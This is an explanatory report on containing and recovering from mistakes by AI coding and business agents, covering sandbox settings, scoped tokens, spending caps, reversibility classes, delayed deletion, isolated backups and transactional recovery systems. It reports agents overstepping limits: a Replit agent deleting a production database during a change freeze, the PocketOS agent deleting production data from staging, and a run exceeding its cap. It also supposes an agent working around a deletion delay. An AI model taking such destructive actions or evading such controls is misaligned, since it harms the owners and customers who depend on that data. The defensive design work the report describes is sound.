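OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published part of the configuration it uses for its own staff:

| Area | Setting |
|---|---|
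| Sandbox | Read-only or workspace editing, with no Full Access |
| Files | The agent may write in the user's development folder |
| Web search | Only pages from OpenAI's stored copies |
| Network | OpenAI's addresses and a Microsoft login page are open, the text-sharing site Pastebin is blocked, and unfamiliar addresses need approval |
| Commands outside the sandbox | Some read-only commands run freely, such as viewing a pull request |
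| Codex's own login credentials | In the operating system's secure store |

Administrators enforce the limits on sandbox mode, web search and network access, so a developer who is tired of prompts cannot switch to Full Access. The file limit is looser, because a development folder often holds all of a person's projects and a mistake in one could damage the others.

### Keeping tests away from production

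Developers usually test changes in a separate staging environment, but the separation protects production only if something enforces it. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted production data.

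Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens that cover one project, or one environment within it. If an agent with a staging token mistakes production for staging, Railway will still refuse its request. Administrators can also restrict an environment so that other team members cannot read its settings, where developers often keep credentials.

The test data must also resemble the real data for testing to reveal mistakes. Testing with invented patients who had one phone number each would not have exposed the flaw in the dental company's plan.

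### Caps on spending, speed and deletions

Hsu and colleagues list controls a bank might put around an agent, including limits on the size and rate of transactions and a budget for each session. Suppose the bakery's agent misreads the refund policy and starts refunding all 1,000 recent orders at $48 each. Without a cap, the bakery loses $48,000. If the payment service caps refunds at $200 a day, the agent can issue only four a day, totaling $192.

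A speed limit gives the owner time to intervene, but it reduces the loss only if someone checks on the agent during that time. At one refund a minute, the agent would need almost 17 hours to finish, and an owner who checked after an hour would find a loss of $2,880.

Deletions need a cap on how much an action would destroy. A limit on the number of requests would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database through a single request. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that caps deletions of files. It holds back the deletions a command would make and cancels them all if there are too many.

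Caps can also fail. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public reports about coding agents, includes a case in which a schedule started 116 runs despite a cap of 17, according to the user's check of the logs.

### Which actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for reversing an action exactly:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
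2. Whoever must restore it already has the authority to do so.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They sort actions into five classes, which for most purposes reduce to three:

| Class | Bakery example | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable | The agent rewrites an unpublished menu and the old version is saved | Restoring the old version |
| Undoable at a cost | It orders too much flour, which the supplier takes back for a $20 fee | A return and the fee |
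| Final | It emails the customer list to a stranger | Nothing can recall it |

Under one suggested policy, an agent may take actions that can be undone and report them afterwards. If undoing an action would cost something, the agent needs approval or an agreed budget first, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which an agent consults a person when it has no guaranteed way to undo an action at an acceptable cost.

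Applying these classes takes judgement. When Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft list, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class than the list did. An action's class can also depend on the setting. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

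Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy other people's work. In one set of tests, somebody else edited a file after an agent had edited it, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight cases. A tool that merged the versions kept the later edit when the changes were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. In Git, the most common version-control system, a standard undo command removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone.

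### Ways to keep an action reversible

Version control saves successive versions of only the files that developers have added to it. Chen and colleagues ran scripted failures 15 times and tried to recover from each. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and work could not continue after any of the 15. When they also deleted the leftover files, work could continue after 12. The other three recoveries failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

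A dry run shows what a command would change without making the changes. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes in a list, and none take effect until the user deploys them.

Delayed deletion leaves time to notice a mistake afterwards. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps:

1. Railway marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours.
2. It emails the administrators.
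3. If somebody cancels during the 48 hours, Railway restores the volume.
4. Otherwise, it destroys the volume and the data.

### Why a backup needs its own credential

Suppose the bakery has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing its live data, and the same chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. But if the agent's token can delete both copies, a single mistake can destroy them together, and the chance may be close to 1 in 100 again. The backup would still protect against a failed disk, but it would offer almost no protection against the agent.

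The owner can check whether a backup is isolated by finding out whether any credential within the agent's reach could delete it, overwrite it or shorten the time the provider keeps it. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a database cluster's backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, or for up to 60 days if the customer chooses. But whoever deletes the cluster through the company's API can also set the number of days to zero, so an agent with that access could still destroy the cluster and its backups in one request.

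It is safer to copy the data out of production through a separate account whose credentials the agent never has. Somebody should also practise restoring from the copy, since the Swedish television producers discovered only after the deletion that their backup had failed. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for database customers, recommends recording how long a practice restore takes and how old the copy is.

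### What Railway changed after the PocketOS deletion

Before PocketOS lost its database, Railway delayed deletions only if the customer made them in its dashboard. Eleven days before that loss, another customer lost a volume that was deleted through the API. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case of disasters, and that the agent's request had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab does not say in the post which copy Railway used to recover the data. PocketOS had no recent copy of its own, so it was fortunate that Railway could recover the data.

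Customers still need exported backups. According to Railway's guide, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and only exported copies survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide's example stores the exports in the same Railway project, where an account-wide token could presumably delete them too. Storing them outside Railway, which the guide also allows, would be safer. Abdelwahab wrote in April that Railway had not finished its work on matching tokens to tasks.

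The delay before a volume is deleted has caused problems for some customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes seeing a deleted volume still on the list, assuming the deletion had failed, and repeating it. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer could not redeploy a service because a volume awaiting deletion still counted towards a storage limit. An agent with the same problem might look for a way around the delay.

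### One deletion under different arrangements

Suppose the bakery's volume holds 1,000 open orders, the shop takes ten new ones an hour, and the agent deletes the volume by mistake. The owner notices an hour later. Trying to rebuild a lost order from payment records and emails costs $5 of staff time. One order in ten cannot be rebuilt and costs another $40, so a lost order costs $9 on average.

Each hour offline costs the shop $100. Once the owner notices, cancelling the deletion takes a few minutes, reopening with an empty volume takes an hour, and restoring a backup takes two.

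| Arrangement | Orders lost | Total cost | Orders lost if nobody notices for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion, no other copy | 1,000 | $9,200 | 1,000 |
| 48-hour delay | 0 | $100 | 1,000 |
| Isolated backup, six hours old | 60 | $840 | 60 |
| Delay and isolated backup | 0 | $100 | 60 |

The delay undoes about 99% of the damage, but only if somebody notices it within 48 hours. The backup undoes 91% and still works after three days, as long as the owner keeps it that long. With more frequent backups, fewer than 60 orders would be lost.

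### Agents that act in transactions

Databases have long used transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Researchers are now applying the idea to agents.

With Cordon, an agent changes a copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Software then checks the whole set of changes and either applies or discards it. Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each contained a harmful step. Cordon stopped the harm in all 45, whereas an ordinary agent caused it every time. They designed the tasks around the risks that Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss more in ordinary use. Having people approve every risky transaction raised the average task time from 26 seconds to 31. Cordon also recovered from all 15 of the scripted failures that Git's restore command could not fix.

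*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends recovery to outside databases. Before the agent changes a row, Planarian saves the old values and records an action that would reverse the change. To roll back, it restores the local files and runs the recorded actions, starting with the most recent. It blocks requests it cannot reverse. Planarian added 1–3% to the time tasks took, compared with 20–59% for full snapshots of the agent's container. The design assumes nobody else is changing the same data, which would not be true of a bakery's order database during opening hours.

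*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work, with its files and conversation restored and a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with this system and 62.2% without it. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, the agent completed 43.9%, fewer than with no rewinding, because its record of the work no longer matched the files.

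AgentRewind's results measure whether the agent finished its tasks, not whether it undid damage. An automatic checker also alerted the agent whenever its work fell short, but an agent that makes a confident error gets no such signal. The PocketOS agent would have had no reason to rewind until somebody told it what it had deleted.

Rewinding can also create errors. If an agent pays a supplier and its owner then restores it to an earlier point in its work, the agent may pay again unless the system has recorded that the first payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this danger in several recovery systems.

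Public reports of recovery in everyday use are less encouraging than the experiments. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports about 38 coding agents and other agent software. Recovery was complete in 19 reports, partial in 54, unsuccessful in 45 and unclear in 10. Rolling back changes led to a full recovery in only one of 15 reports. In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes.

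These numbers do not measure how often recovery fails, because most of the reports come from sites where users describe problems. But Hapuarachchi also found that none of the 38 products could reverse an agent's completed actions in outside services, a finding that does not depend on which users reported problems.

### What recovery cannot reach

A backup can't undo a leaked customer list or a sent message, and a payment may be recoverable only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. An outbox like Cordon's helps by holding these actions until they pass a check, but a message that passes by mistake can't be taken back once it is sent.

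Stopping an agent can also cause a loss. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, give the example of an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands far more personal data than it should, and a security monitor ends the process. The data stays private, but the user loses the deposit and the flat. Bhatia and Neuman propose that permission to pay should include a way to recover the money if the rest of the job fails. This would work only if the recipient had agreed to return it.

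Logs alone do not prevent damage. OpenAI records its agents' tool results, approvals and network requests. After a security alert, an AI system reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to read a log and stop it. If the deletion had been delayed by 48 hours, someone who read the log the next morning could have cancelled it.

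An error can go unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. Railway keeps scheduled backups for three months at most. If an agent had been adding invented records to a table for four months, all of those backups would contain some of them. A log could still help identify the false entries. In Hapuarachchi's collection, logs were the only recovery tool that never failed outright, although they led to a full recovery in only seven of 25 reports.

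### Whether easy recovery invites carelessness

Bhatia and Neuman warn that if recovery becomes easy and reliable, developers may put less effort into checking what the user wanted. They have not tested this hypothesis.

By the bakery's figures, a mistaken deletion costs $100 with the 48-hour delay instead of $9,200, so carelessness would have to make such deletions 92 times as common to cancel the benefit. With only the isolated backup, it would have to make them 11 times as common. Both figures assume that the owner notices the deletion within an hour and that recovery works, and Hapuarachchi's reports give reason to doubt the latter. Someone who becomes less careful because they have an untested backup could end up worse off than someone who knows they have no backup.

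Carelessness is more dangerous when it spreads from actions that people can undo to those they cannot. An owner who has restored several files without trouble may start approving emails and payments just as casually. A company can guard against this by removing approval prompts only for actions it has practised undoing, and keeping them for actions that cannot be undone.

Saving copies of files in advance may not remove many approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, on tasks such as banking and customer service. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every change. Saving copies would have removed one of those prompts.
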